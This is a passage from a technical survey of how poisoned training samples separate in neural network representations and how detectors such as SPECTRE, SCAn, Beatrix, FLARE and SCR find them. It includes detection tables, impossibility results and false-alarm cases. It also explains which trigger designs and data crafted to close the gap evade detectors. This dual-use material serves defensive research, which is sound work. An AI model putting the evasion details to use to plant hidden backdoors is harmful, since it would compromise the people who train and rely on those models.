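We would expect these failures if the poison shifts the representations along a direction in which clean samples vary little, because the direction of greatest variance would not capture that shift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean samples have a standard deviation of 10 in a wide direction and 1 in a narrow one, and the poisoned 5% lie 6 units away in the narrow direction.

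Whitening solves this problem if the defender knows the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean samples. It replaces each representation *h* with

Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>(*h* − μ),

which rescales the data so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the wide direction drops from 100 to 1. In the narrow direction, the clean samples keep their variance of 1, but the poison raises the variance of the whole class to 2.7. The direction of greatest variance is now the one that separates the groups.

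The defender has only the mixed class of clean and poisoned samples. Whitening with that class's covariance would make the variance exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* explains that searching for the direction of greatest variance then amounts to picking one at random.

SPECTRE, a detector by Hayase and colleagues, uses robust estimates of the clean data's mean and covariance, which a small share of unusual samples can't distort much. The estimator's guarantee assumes that clean data follow a Gaussian distribution and that there are at least on the order of *D*²/ε² samples, where *D* is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that means billions of samples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

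To get around this, SPECTRE first keeps only the *k* directions in which the mixed class varies most. This brings back a weaker form of the problem, because the direction that separates the poison has to be one of those *k*. In an experiment with 31 poisoned pictures, *k* had to be at least about 85. In another, with 500 clean-label pictures, the covariance estimate broke down when *k* was above 55. SPECTRE tries many values of *k* and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score. It finds the target class the same way.

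Even after whitening, the poison may stand out in more than one direction, for example if the attacker has used several trigger pixels. SPECTRE handles this with a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which was a response to methods that look along one direction at a time and miss outliers lying in others. For a whitened sample *z*, the score is

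*z*<sup>T</sup>*Qz* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(*C* − *I*)/(‖*C*‖ − 1)),

where *C* is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖*C*‖ its largest variance in any direction, *I* the identity matrix and Tr(*Q*) the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. If α is 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of *z*. If α is very large, only the direction of greatest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives that direction a weight of *e*⁴, or about 55, against 1 for a direction in which the poison adds nothing. In a test with two trigger pixels and 250 poisoned pictures, this setting missed 30 of them, compared with 69 for squared length and 97 for the single direction.

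To see which steps matter, they also ran two other versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitens with the ordinary covariance of the mixed class. The table shows how many poisoned pictures each version removed in five of their experiments.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
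| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Robust whitening matters most when there is little poison. But ordinary whitening caught all of the clean-label poison, which is better than the theory suggests. This may be because it hides the direction of the poison but not the length of the poisoned vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the average squared length after ordinary whitening is about 13 for poisoned samples and 1.4 for clean ones. With 60 dimensions, the same difference of about 12 would be about as large as the normal variation between clean samples, so a test based on length alone would catch only some of the poison.

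### Variation shared across classes

A defender can also estimate the clean covariance from other classes. SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, treats each representation as the sum of two independent parts,

*r* = μ<sub>*c*</sub> + *e*,

where μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the identity of class *c* and *e* is variation that follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression.

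SCAn estimates the covariance *S* of the variation from a small set of trusted clean samples drawn from all classes. It then fits each class of the training set first as a single group and then as two groups with centres μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and the same covariance *S*. To find the two groups, it alternates between estimating the centres and reassigning the samples by their position along *S*<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>). Multiplying by *S*<sup>−1</sup> reduces the weight of directions in which clean samples vary a lot, much as whitening does. A class is suspicious if two groups fit it much better than one.

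The assumption that classes vary in the same ways is reasonable for faces and traffic signs, but less so for CIFAR-10, because birds and trucks vary differently.

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn to catch their source-specific attack. They had found that an ordinary trigger largely determines the representation by itself. When they put the trigger on 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, the model gave the target label to 55% of signs with the trigger from all classes and 98.7% of unrelated pictures with it. When they plotted the representations along the two directions of greatest variance, poisoned signs from two source classes partly overlapped but were distinct from the clean target class. Once they added correctly labelled pictures with the trigger to the training set, poisoned and clean signs mixed in such a plot, and Activation Clustering could no longer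 tell the target class from the others.

This differs from Chen and colleagues' digit classifier, where the poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of their source classes. They suggest the method works because the network has to keep source and target classes apart but doesn't have to learn differences within a class. The two findings come from different networks and data sets, and poisoned and clean samples separate in both, but for different reasons.

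Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, criticise SCAn on three grounds. SCAn tests for a difference in means, which can be small when every image has its own trigger. It assumes that the representations are Gaussian, but about 60% of the features they tested were not. Its test statistic depends on the share of samples that are poisoned as well as the distance between the means, so when samples arrive one at a time, SCAn needs about 50 poisoned ones to become reliable.

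### Detection rates on six standard attacks

Qi and colleagues compared these four detectors on the six CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, each with 150 poisoned pictures in the target class. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that each detector removed, averaged over three runs. It lists the attacks from the highest silhouette score (patch) to the lowest (blended image).

| Attack | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
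|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 0.0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Source-specific patch | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended image | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

These rates favour the defender. Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random flips and crops of the pictures and reported whichever gave the better detection result, but a real defender wouldn't know which training method to choose.

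The silhouette score predicts the performance of Spectral Signatures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 across the six attacks. This makes sense because both use distances without rescaling them. The score is a poor predictor for the other detectors. SCAn removed all the source-specific poison, which has the second-lowest score, but only 63% of the dynamic poison, which has the second-highest. Activation Clustering found none of the invisible poison and a third of the clean-label poison, although the two attacks have almost the same score. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison whatever the score.

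Several of the averages probably combine complete successes with complete failures. Rates close to 33% and 67% suggest that a detector caught nearly everything in one or two of the three runs and nothing in the others. Activation Clustering's zeros have a similar explanation, because in this experiment it removed only clusters that made up less than 35% of a class. Against the blended and invisible attacks, it removed no clean samples either, so every cluster k-means produced must have held at least 35% of its class. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a poisoned share of 3% has to be very far from the clean samples before k-means splits it off.

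Poisoned pictures are easier to detect when there are more of them. After Qi and colleagues doubled the number to 300, Activation Clustering caught 85% of the blended ones and SCAn caught 95%, but Activation Clustering still caught none of the invisible ones.

A high removal rate does not always stop the attack. Spectral Signatures removed 88% of the dynamic attack's poisoned pictures, leaving about 18 on average, and the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after retraining. For the invisible attack, it left about 55 poisoned pictures, but the success rate fell to 1%. Whether an attack survives therefore depends on both how many poisoned samples the detector misses and how many the attack needs.

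SPECTRE's lead also depends on the data set. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, it removed all the patched pictures but none of the dynamic, source-specific or blended ones, of which Spectral Signatures removed 96%, 98% and 71% respectively. SPECTRE probably chose the wrong class, since it removed samples only from the class with the highest score. Spectral Signatures avoids that risk by removing samples from all 43 classes, but it also removed nearly 18% of the clean pictures. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the blended and patched poison, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none.

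### Correlations between activations

Beatrix, the detector of Ma and colleagues, can find a difference between poisoned and clean samples even if they have the same mean, by measuring how activations occur together. In an image classifier, a layer consists of channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture.

Suppose two channels each respond with strength 1 at one position and 3 at the other. In a clean picture, both channels are strongest at the same position, so their responses are (1, 3) and (1, 3). In a poisoned picture, they are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each channel's average is 2 in both pictures. Many networks form the last hidden layer by averaging each channel over all positions, so these two channels would have the same values there for both pictures. But if we multiply the two channels' responses at each position and add the products,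 we get 10 for the clean picture and 6 for the poisoned one.

The Gram matrix collects these sums for every pair of channels. If *V* is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is *VV*<sup>T</sup>. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying them and takes the corresponding root of each sum, which gives strong activations more influence. Ma and colleagues found that powers above the fourth brought little improvement.

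For each entry, Beatrix computes the median over trusted clean pictures of the class and the median distance from that median. An entry is abnormal if it differs from the median by more than 10 times this distance. A picture's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside the normal range. Medians are useful because a few bad samples hardly affect them. With 30 trusted pictures per class, Beatrix still identified the target class when five of them were secretly poisoned.

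Ma and colleagues tested it on an attack in which each picture's trigger works only on that picture. They trained one backdoored network for each possible target class and measured how well the detectors identified that class. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of target classes found with the share of flagged classes that were targets.

| Detector | GTSRB, fixed trigger | GTSRB, one trigger per picture | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, one trigger per picture |
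|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

On GTSRB, Activation Clustering failed mainly by raising false alarms. It detected 32 of the 43 target classes but also flagged about 500 of the 1,806 clean classes.

The attacker in this test trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, which gives the attacker more power than in ordinary poisoning. The comparison also omits SPECTRE, which removed 99.8% of the dynamic poison in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker could only alter the data. So the results show that a difference in means is sometimes not enough to detect poisoned samples, but not that every detector based on means would fail.

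The Gram matrix is also large. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs, including each channel paired with itself, and using the first four powers gives more than half a million numbers per picture. Guo and colleagues found that Beatrix fails when the representation has more than about 9,000 dimensions.

### Neighbours from layer to layer

Topological Evolution Dynamics, or TED, follows an input through the whole network. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean validation samples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the input's predicted class. *TED-LaST* (2025) writes the result for a network with *N* layers as

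TED(*x*) = [*K*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *K*<sub>2</sub>(*x*), …, *K*<sub>*N*</sub>(*x*)],

where *K*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) is the rank at layer *l*. An ordinary bird might have the ranks 6, 2, 1, 1, because birds soon become its nearest neighbours. A horse with a trigger, which the network also classifies as a bird, might have the ranks 40, 55, 20, 1 if it stays among horses until late in the network. An outlier detector trained on the ranks of clean samples can then flag the unusual sequence.

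TED looks for an unusual path through the layers, so it does not need a gap in the last hidden layer. This fits the earlier suggestion that a poisoned horse may still be close to other horses in the early layers. TED is better suited to screening triggered inputs than to finding clean-label poison in a training set, because the marked birds in that set start out among other birds.

Ranks are useful because they stay the same if a layer stretches all distances equally, but they discard the distances themselves. A sample far from all the clean data still has a nearest neighbour, and if that neighbour is a bird, the sample gets rank 1 like an ordinary bird. According to *TED++* (2025), this is why TED fails on harder attacks, including the two that Qi and colleagues designed to reduce the separation. In spaces with many dimensions, distances tend to become nearly equal, so a sample off the manifold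 of clean data can easily count as a neighbour. *TED++* therefore also checks, layer by layer, whether the sample stays within a narrow tube around that manifold.

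## When the separation weakens or disappears

In most of the attacks described so far, every triggered picture gets the same label, so a network that has detected the trigger can ignore the rest of the picture. The explanations for the separation all rely on this to some extent, so we can test them on attacks where the label also depends on the picture's content, or where the trigger consists of things the network already recognises.

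### Labels that depend on the true class

In an all-to-all attack, the network's output must depend on both whether the trigger is present and what the picture shows. Suppose that in the earlier three-class example, the trigger turns horses into ships, ships into birds and birds into horses. To move each class's mean scores to those of its target class, the scores for horse, ship and bird must change by (−8, 8, 0) for horses, (0, −8, 8) for ships and (8, 0, −8) for birds. These shifts average to zero, so the scores have no common shift that marks the trigger.

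An untargeted attack gives each poisoned picture a random label. The network can learn from the trigger only that the label is unpredictable, so its best prediction for a new triggered picture is to give every class the same probability. With ten classes, that prediction would be wrong 90% of the time. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 76% to 93% for seven such attacks on CIFAR-10. To fit the random labels in the training set, the network has to memorise the poisoned pictures one by one.

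Hou and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of 2,000 training images, about 200 of them poisoned, at several depths of a ResNet-18. With a patch trigger, poisoned and clean images separated in shallow and middle layers, such as the sixth and tenth, under both kinds of attack. For the all-to-all attack, the separation faded in deeper layers. With a warping trigger and all-to-all labels, the separation was hardly visible in most layers.

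The disentanglement account predicted the result for the patch, since a fixed shift can support an all-to-all attack in an earlier layer but not in the last one. The object manifold account did less well, because if the trigger were simply another object to recognise, the triggered pictures should group more tightly in deeper layers, whatever their labels.

But latent separability is about whether poisoned and clean samples separate within each class, and the fading doesn't show that they merge there. The plots contain all ten classes, and samples gather by label near the output, so the 200 poisoned pictures spread over ten groups, about 20 in each. They would stop looking like one cluster even if each set of 20 stayed apart from the clean samples around it.

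The results for Activation Clustering, which works on the last hidden layer, suggest that poisoned and clean samples stayed apart in some all-to-all attacks. In seven such attacks, it caught at most 0.04% of the poison but removed about 10% of the clean pictures. If the two groups had been evenly mixed, it would have removed about 10% of the poison too. There were 45,000 clean pictures in ten classes, so 10% is almost exactly the clean part of one class. Accuracy after retraining also fell by about ten points, as it would if the network had lost one class. The algorithm therefore seems to have split one class correctly but discarded the clean cluster, though it is unclear why it would pick the larger one. Chen and colleagues' all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, where the same method sorted nearly every sample correctly, also shows that all-to-all labels don't always remove the separation.

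Hou and colleagues use all-to-all attacks to challenge the idea that networks learn backdoors early. With a single target class, attack success approached 100% within the first ten epochs, but with all-to-all labels it stayed below clean accuracy. This is an exception to the finding that networks fit poisoned samples first. It is weaker evidence about when the network learns to detect the trigger. An all-to-all attack can't succeed on a picture until the network can also identify what the picture shows, so a network could detect the trigger in the first epoch and still have a low attack success rate.

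They also used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that most influence the prediction. In their examples, when the patch had one target class, Grad-CAM marked a small area around the patch. With all-to-all or random labels, it instead marked the ordinary content, and the marked area was larger than for the corresponding clean picture. This fits the argument that the network can no longer rely on the trigger alone.

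### Pooling all the layers

FLARE, the detector that Hou and colleagues built on these observations (a journal version followed in 2025), collects unusual activations from every hidden layer. For each channel, the network already stores the mean and variance of the activations. FLARE replaces each activation with the height of a bell curve with that mean and variance, then keeps only the lowest value in the channel. If a channel has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and activations of 0.2, −0.5 and 4, the heights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.0001, so FLARE keeps 0.0001. An activation of −4 would give the same result. (The printed formula lacks the square in the exponent that this requires, presumably by mistake.)

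FLARE joins the values from all layers into one long vector per picture, compresses the vectors with UMAP and applies a density-based clustering algorithm to the whole training set at once. The last layers separate the ordinary classes, which would split the clean data into many clusters, so FLARE drops layers from the end, one at a time, until most of the data form one cluster. It then splits the data into two clusters and raises the density required for each to remain a single cluster. It labels the one that survives over the wider range of densities as poison, assuming that a shared trigger makes poisoned pictures compact.

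A trigger that leads to ten different labels can still produce one cluster, because the method does not sort pictures by label. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that each detector caught at a 10% poison rate.

| Trigger | Labels | Activation Clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One target | 99.5% | 100% |
| Patch | All-to-all | 0.0% | 100% |
| Patch | Random | 0.7% | 100% |
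| Warping | One target | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| Warping | All-to-all | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Warping | Random | 0.3% | 80.5% |

Across the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE's worst result was the one in the last row, and FLARE never removed more than 0.3% of the clean pictures. In the most informative case, the all-to-all warping attack, plots of single layers showed almost no separation, so either the difference was too faint to see in any one layer or t-SNE hid it.

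FLARE did much worse in a later comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested it on twelve single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, with poison rates of 1% to 5%. It caught 41% of the poison on average, but 7% or less in seven of the attacks and at least 88% in the other five. Against an invisible, sample-specific trigger at a 5% poison rate, it caught 0.9% of the poison and removed half of the clean pictures. Hou and colleagues, however, report nearly 100% detection for the same type of attack at every rate from 2% to 10%.

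A detector that must label one of two clusters as poisoned will fail badly when it picks the wrong one, so these failures can occur even if the groups don't overlap. They still show that FLARE's success depends on details of the set-up. Yang and colleagues did not test all-to-all or untargeted attacks, where FLARE has its clearest advantage.

### Where the gap peaks with a single target

The gap can also shrink in the last layers when every triggered image gets the same label. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) measured the cosine similarity between each test image's activations and the mean activations of clean images from the target class, at every layer of two networks. For six attacks, the difference between clean and triggered images grew with depth, peaked at what they call the critical layer, and then shrank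 as the triggered images' activations became more similar to the target-class mean.

For a patch trigger on GTSRB, a traffic sign data set, poisoned and clean samples had similar cosines by the last layer of the feature extractor. This late convergence follows from the neural collapse argument but not from the strong-signal explanation. The patch determined the label by itself, so under the strong-signal explanation it should have changed the representation substantially.

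However, groups with similar cosines to the mean can still be separate. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees from the mean. Clean pictures could lie at that angle in all directions, while triggered pictures lie at it in only one. Jebreel and colleagues also show the two groups overlapping in a projection onto the directions of greatest variance, but Hayase and colleagues found that such projections can hide a gap.

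The difference in the earlier layers is large enough to help detect poisoned samples. Jebreel and colleagues add up the cosines over three layers, the last of which is the one where clean pictures move most sharply towards their class mean. On GTSRB, this method caught nearly all triggered signs in all six attacks and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean signs. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer may therefore miss a gap that was present a few layers earlier.

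### Source-specific triggers

In a source-specific attack, the trigger changes the label only for pictures from chosen classes, so the network has to combine the trigger with features of those classes. Tang and colleagues confirmed that networks learn this rule. In one test on traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered signs from the source class but only 12% of those from other classes. With more correctly labelled examples in the training set, the rate for other classes fell below 5%.

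The three-class example suggests why the poisoned samples end up closer to the clean ones. With an ordinary trigger, a single shift has to move both horses and ships to the bird side, and even the best shift leaves each group's mean separated from the bird mean by half the distance between two clean class means. If only horses must move, changing the scores by (−7, 0, 7) puts the horse mean at (1, 0, 7). Its distance from the bird mean, (0, 0, 8), is then only an eighth of the distance between two clean class means. The correctly labelled ships also limit the shift. If it adds 8 or more to the bird score without also raising the ship score, triggered ships will look like birds. An ordinary attack has no such limit, and training can push the poisoned samples well past the clean birds.

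So the disentanglement account predicts a weaker gap here even if the shift is the same for every picture. The strong-signal and shortcut explanations also predict a weaker gap, so we can't use the attack to determine which of the three is right.

In Tang and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, a source-specific trigger made poisoned samples hard to distinguish from clean ones by distance alone, but they were still displaced relative to the way clean samples vary. With each detector set to find 95% of the target classes, the share of clean classes that Activation Clustering flagged by mistake rose from 0% for an ordinary trigger to 77.5% for the source-specific one. For SCAn, which estimates ordinary variation from all classes together, the share rose from 0% to only 0.15%.

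Other researchers report conflicting results on how well SCAn finds this difference. It removed all the source-specific poison in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it failed to identify the poisoned class on any of the three data sets that Yang and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues' own detector caught at least 99.8% of the same poison, so the difference was present but SCAn failed to detect it.

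### Triggers made of ordinary objects

A composite trigger is a combination of things the network already recognises. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained one network to answer "bird" when a picture contains both an aeroplane and a car, and another to detect a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead. The attacker controls the training, as in some of the warping attacks.

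The network needs no new direction to represent a trigger made of ordinary objects, such as an aeroplane and a car appearing together. Suppose the last hidden layer has features for aeroplane (*a*), car (*c*) and bird (*b*), each equal to 8 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. Let the aeroplane score be *a*, the car score *c*, and the bird score *b* + *a* + *c* − 4. An aeroplane alone then scores 8 for "aeroplane" and 4 for "bird", so the network classifies it correctly. An aeroplane with a car scores 8 for "aeroplane", 8 for "car" and 12 for "bird", so the network outputs "bird". A bird alone scores 4 for "bird" and 0 for the others. The last layer alone implements the backdoor, and the features below it are those of an ordinary classifier.

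Lin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. A patch trigger greatly raised the largest activations in the hidden layers, while a composite trigger raised them very little. They also trained a version in which the network could rely on the visible seam between two pasted pictures. The network did use the seam, attack success rose from 81% to 98%, and a scanner that had missed the first backdoor detected this one.

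The exactly solvable models rely on a direction that clean data use little or not at all, so they predicted that composite triggers would be different. But reusing existing features is not enough to put poisoned samples among clean ones. In the example above, the poisoned pictures are at (8, 8, 0) and the clean birds at (0, 0, 8), about 14 units apart. If a real network arranged its features this way, a detector should find the poison easily.

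Lin and colleagues tested scanners that examine a finished model, not detectors that search a training set. The best evidence on those detectors is the comparison by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in which the composite attack had by far the lowest orthogonality score and evaded three of four detectors. These results suggest that later layers moved the combination closer to the target class, but nobody in these studies measured the distance, and the detection rates may be based on only a few pictures.

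### Data designed to close the gap

Qi and colleagues showed that poisoned data designed to reduce the separation can lower the silhouette score to about 0.1 and evade all four detectors they tested. By the same rough conversion as before, a typical clean sample is then only about 1.1 times as far from the poisoned samples as from other clean ones, compared with 1.9 times for the ordinary patch. The backdoors still worked, so latent separability does not hold in general.

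The poisoned and clean samples may still have differed. When Qi and colleagues fitted a flat boundary using the true poisoned/clean labels, the two groups' distances from it still differed somewhat. This is fairly weak evidence, because fitting a boundary produces some difference between any two groups. With 150 poisoned samples in 64 dimensions, even a random group of that size would appear shifted by about √(64/150), or 0.65 standard deviations, along the direction that best separates it from the rest.

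Yang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because their detector, SCR, does not use the poison labels. For each training picture, SCR weights the representations of 30 trusted pictures from the same class so that their average is as close as possible to the picture's own representation, and subtracts that average. It then looks for a shift that the remainders have in common. On one of Qi and colleagues' two attacks, SCR caught 98.6% to 99.8% of the poison on three data sets.

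Two variations of SCR suggest what this remaining difference looks like. One subtracted the plain average of the trusted pictures, and the average detection rate over all attacks fell from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on TinyImageNet, because ordinary variation within the class hid the poison. The other scored samples by the length of the remainder instead of its direction, and the rates fell to 70% and 25%. Many poisoned samples were thus displaced in the same direction, as the disentanglement account would suggest, but were not unusually far from the clean ones.

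SCR has two advantages over the detectors that Qi and colleagues defeated. It uses activations from before the network averages over positions, so the difference it finds may be smaller or absent in the last hidden layer. Its CIFAR-10 test also used more poisoned pictures, 500 instead of 150.

Qi and colleagues found that their attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned samples approached 1,000. This matches the solvable models, in which more poison makes the network rely more on the trigger. More poison would help detectors even if the representations stayed the same, because the variance it adds to the class grows with its share. FLARE's 92% detection rate against the other attack may therefore not hold with less poison, since Hou and colleagues measured it at a 10% poison rate, or 5,000 pictures.

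Qi and colleagues considered it an open question whether poisoned data alone can make poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable. They note that attackers who control the training process have already done this, so a backdoor can work without the separation.

### When the trigger alone determines the label

In many of these cases, separation is strongest when the trigger alone determines the label. The fairest comparison is between the two patch attacks in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where the silhouette score was 0.47 when the trigger alone determined the label and 0.29 when the label also depended on the source class. The fading of the all-to-all patch in deep layers fits this pattern, as does self-supervised training, where the trigger determines no label and poisoned pictures mostly stay near the classes they resemble.

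But some triggers that determine the label by themselves are clear exceptions to this pattern. A blended image scores 0.26, lower than the source-specific patch. For the patch on GTSRB, the gap had largely closed by the last layer, at least as measured by cosines. A composite trigger is also an exception, because the combination of objects is enough to produce the target label.

The composite trigger suggests a second condition for separation, that the network does not already represent the trigger for its ordinary task. This might also explain the blended image. A faint second photograph consists partly of broad patterns of light and dark, which vary a lot between clean pictures, and in the solvable models triggers in such directions are harder to learn. The blended attack did have the lowest success rate of the six, at 89%. But no experiment has tested this explanation directly, and it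 does not explain the patch on GTSRB, which is as artificial as the one on CIFAR-10.

Separation may also depend on the task. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found no apparent cluster of poisoned samples in a projection of the audio encoder's output when speech models were attacked on age prediction. A defender who knows only that a trigger determines the label therefore can't be sure that the last hidden layer will reveal it.

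## Whether a trigger can be told from a natural feature

Ordinary objects can serve as triggers, so it is unclear what distinguishes a trigger from any other feature that helps a network predict a label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the two can't be distinguished without assumptions about the data or the attack. If they are right, backdoor detection is ill-defined without such assumptions, and a separate group in representation space doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data.

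### Triggers that look like features

Outlier detectors use methods from robust statistics, where guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, such as that they roughly follow a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no formal description of this kind for photographs. Without one, there is no basis for an algorithm to treat a red square on 1% of the pictures differently from a hat or a grassy background.

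They demonstrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing their labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network's prediction towards "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is right, so it is hard to say why a detector should remove it.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball". This is a weaker example than the hat, because the changed picture does contain a tennis ball, so the answer is partly correct. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that act like injected triggers in unpoisoned networks, including one that makes a network label every picture of a cat "bird". *Natural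 Backdoor Datasets* (2022) finds everyday objects in ImageNet and another public collection that work as triggers when a network trains on suitable classes.

Natural triggers cause false alarms in scanners that search a trained network for a small pattern that changes its predictions. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes an unpoisoned network with two similar classes. A pattern resembling the central symbol of one class made the network mistake samples of the other class for that class, and two scanners reported a backdoor.

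*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to distinguish such patterns from injected triggers. It finds the smallest set of features that separates the two classes, and counts a trigger as injected only if it relies on different features. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The method assumes that the attacker's trigger doesn't rely on features that already distinguish the two classes. A trigger built from those features would presumably pass as natural.

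### An impossibility theorem for poisoned data

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the claim. In its setting, an attacker replaces some of the training samples with samples from another distribution, and a detector has to decide whether this has happened. The detector has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean samples, but not the attacker's. If there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss.

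If the number of possible samples is a finite but large *M*, a detector that errs with probability at most α against every attack needs at least about

√(β*M* ln(1/(2α)))

training samples, where β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions can overlap. For pictures of CIFAR-10's size, *M* is 256<sup>3072</sup>. With α at 10% and β at 0.1%, the detector would need more than 10<sup>3697</sup> pictures.

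To see where the square root comes from, suppose every possible picture is equally common in the clean data, and the attacker draws from a secret 0.1% of them. The attacker's pictures look as random as the clean ones until some of them repeat, which becomes likely only when the number drawn approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

The clean pictures in this example are random noise, and photographs have far more structure. The theorem also applies whether or not the backdoor works, as long as the attacker's samples differ from the clean ones. It therefore shows that every detector needs assumptions, as Khaddaj and colleagues claimed, but it doesn't rule out one that works well on photographs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

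### Clusters without an attacker

A detector can assume that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in a network's representations, but an ordinary class can also split into clusters. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) combined ImageNet classes into 13 broad classes of four each and trained networks on the broad labels alone. Clustering the representations recovered the original classes poorly when the four in each group were naturally related, but much better when they were grouped at random, especially near the end of the network.

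Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when samples sharing a label have little in common, the simplest solution for the network may be to learn separate features for each kind. This explanation also fits dirty-label poison, since marked horses and ships have little in common with the birds whose label they share. But it would apply equally to a correctly labelled "crane" class that contained both birds and construction machines.

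A natural group of samples can behave like poison. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) applied k-means to the representations of chest X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung, and found clusters in which a high proportion of the images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Like a trigger, a drain predicts the label without being part of the disease, and the network did far worse on patients without one. Most X-rays in this class show a drain, so a detector that discards the smaller cluster could remove the untreated patients, who are the most important to diagnose.

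Chance can also cause false alarms. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran Activation Clustering on five networks trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. It flagged nothing in three of them, but 1,731 pictures in one and 1,499 in another. Tamang does not explain these false alarms. The detector flagged a cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class, and these counts are 34.6% and 30.0% of a class of 5,000. In each of the two networks, one ordinary class probably split just unevenly enough for its smaller cluster to fall below the cut-off. The cut-off probably also explains why the detector caught none of the poison at a 10% poison rate, where poisoned pictures made up half of the target class.

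Small natural groups are especially at risk of being treated like poisoned samples. *Mithridates* (2023) reduced the cats in CIFAR-10 to 500 pictures, the same number as there were poisoned pictures in the red-square example, and looked for training settings that make backdoors harder to learn. Those settings also lowered accuracy on cats. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) similarly found that a privacy defence that filters out memorised samples removed samples from minority groups more often than from majority groups.

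An overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of the clean data. A detector that removes every picture of that subgroup and nothing else has a false-alarm rate of only 1%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating poison screening within ordinary subgroups.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as any function that assigns 1 to pictures with some property and 0 to the rest. The feature's support is the set of training pictures with the value 1. For the red square, the support is the 500 marked pictures.

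To measure strength, they train networks on random subsets of the training set. The output function *g*(*k*) is the average margin on a picture with the feature when the subset contains exactly *k* other pictures with the feature and not the picture itself. The margin is again the labelled class's lead over the next-highest score. The strength is the change in this output when one more such picture joins the subset:

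*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

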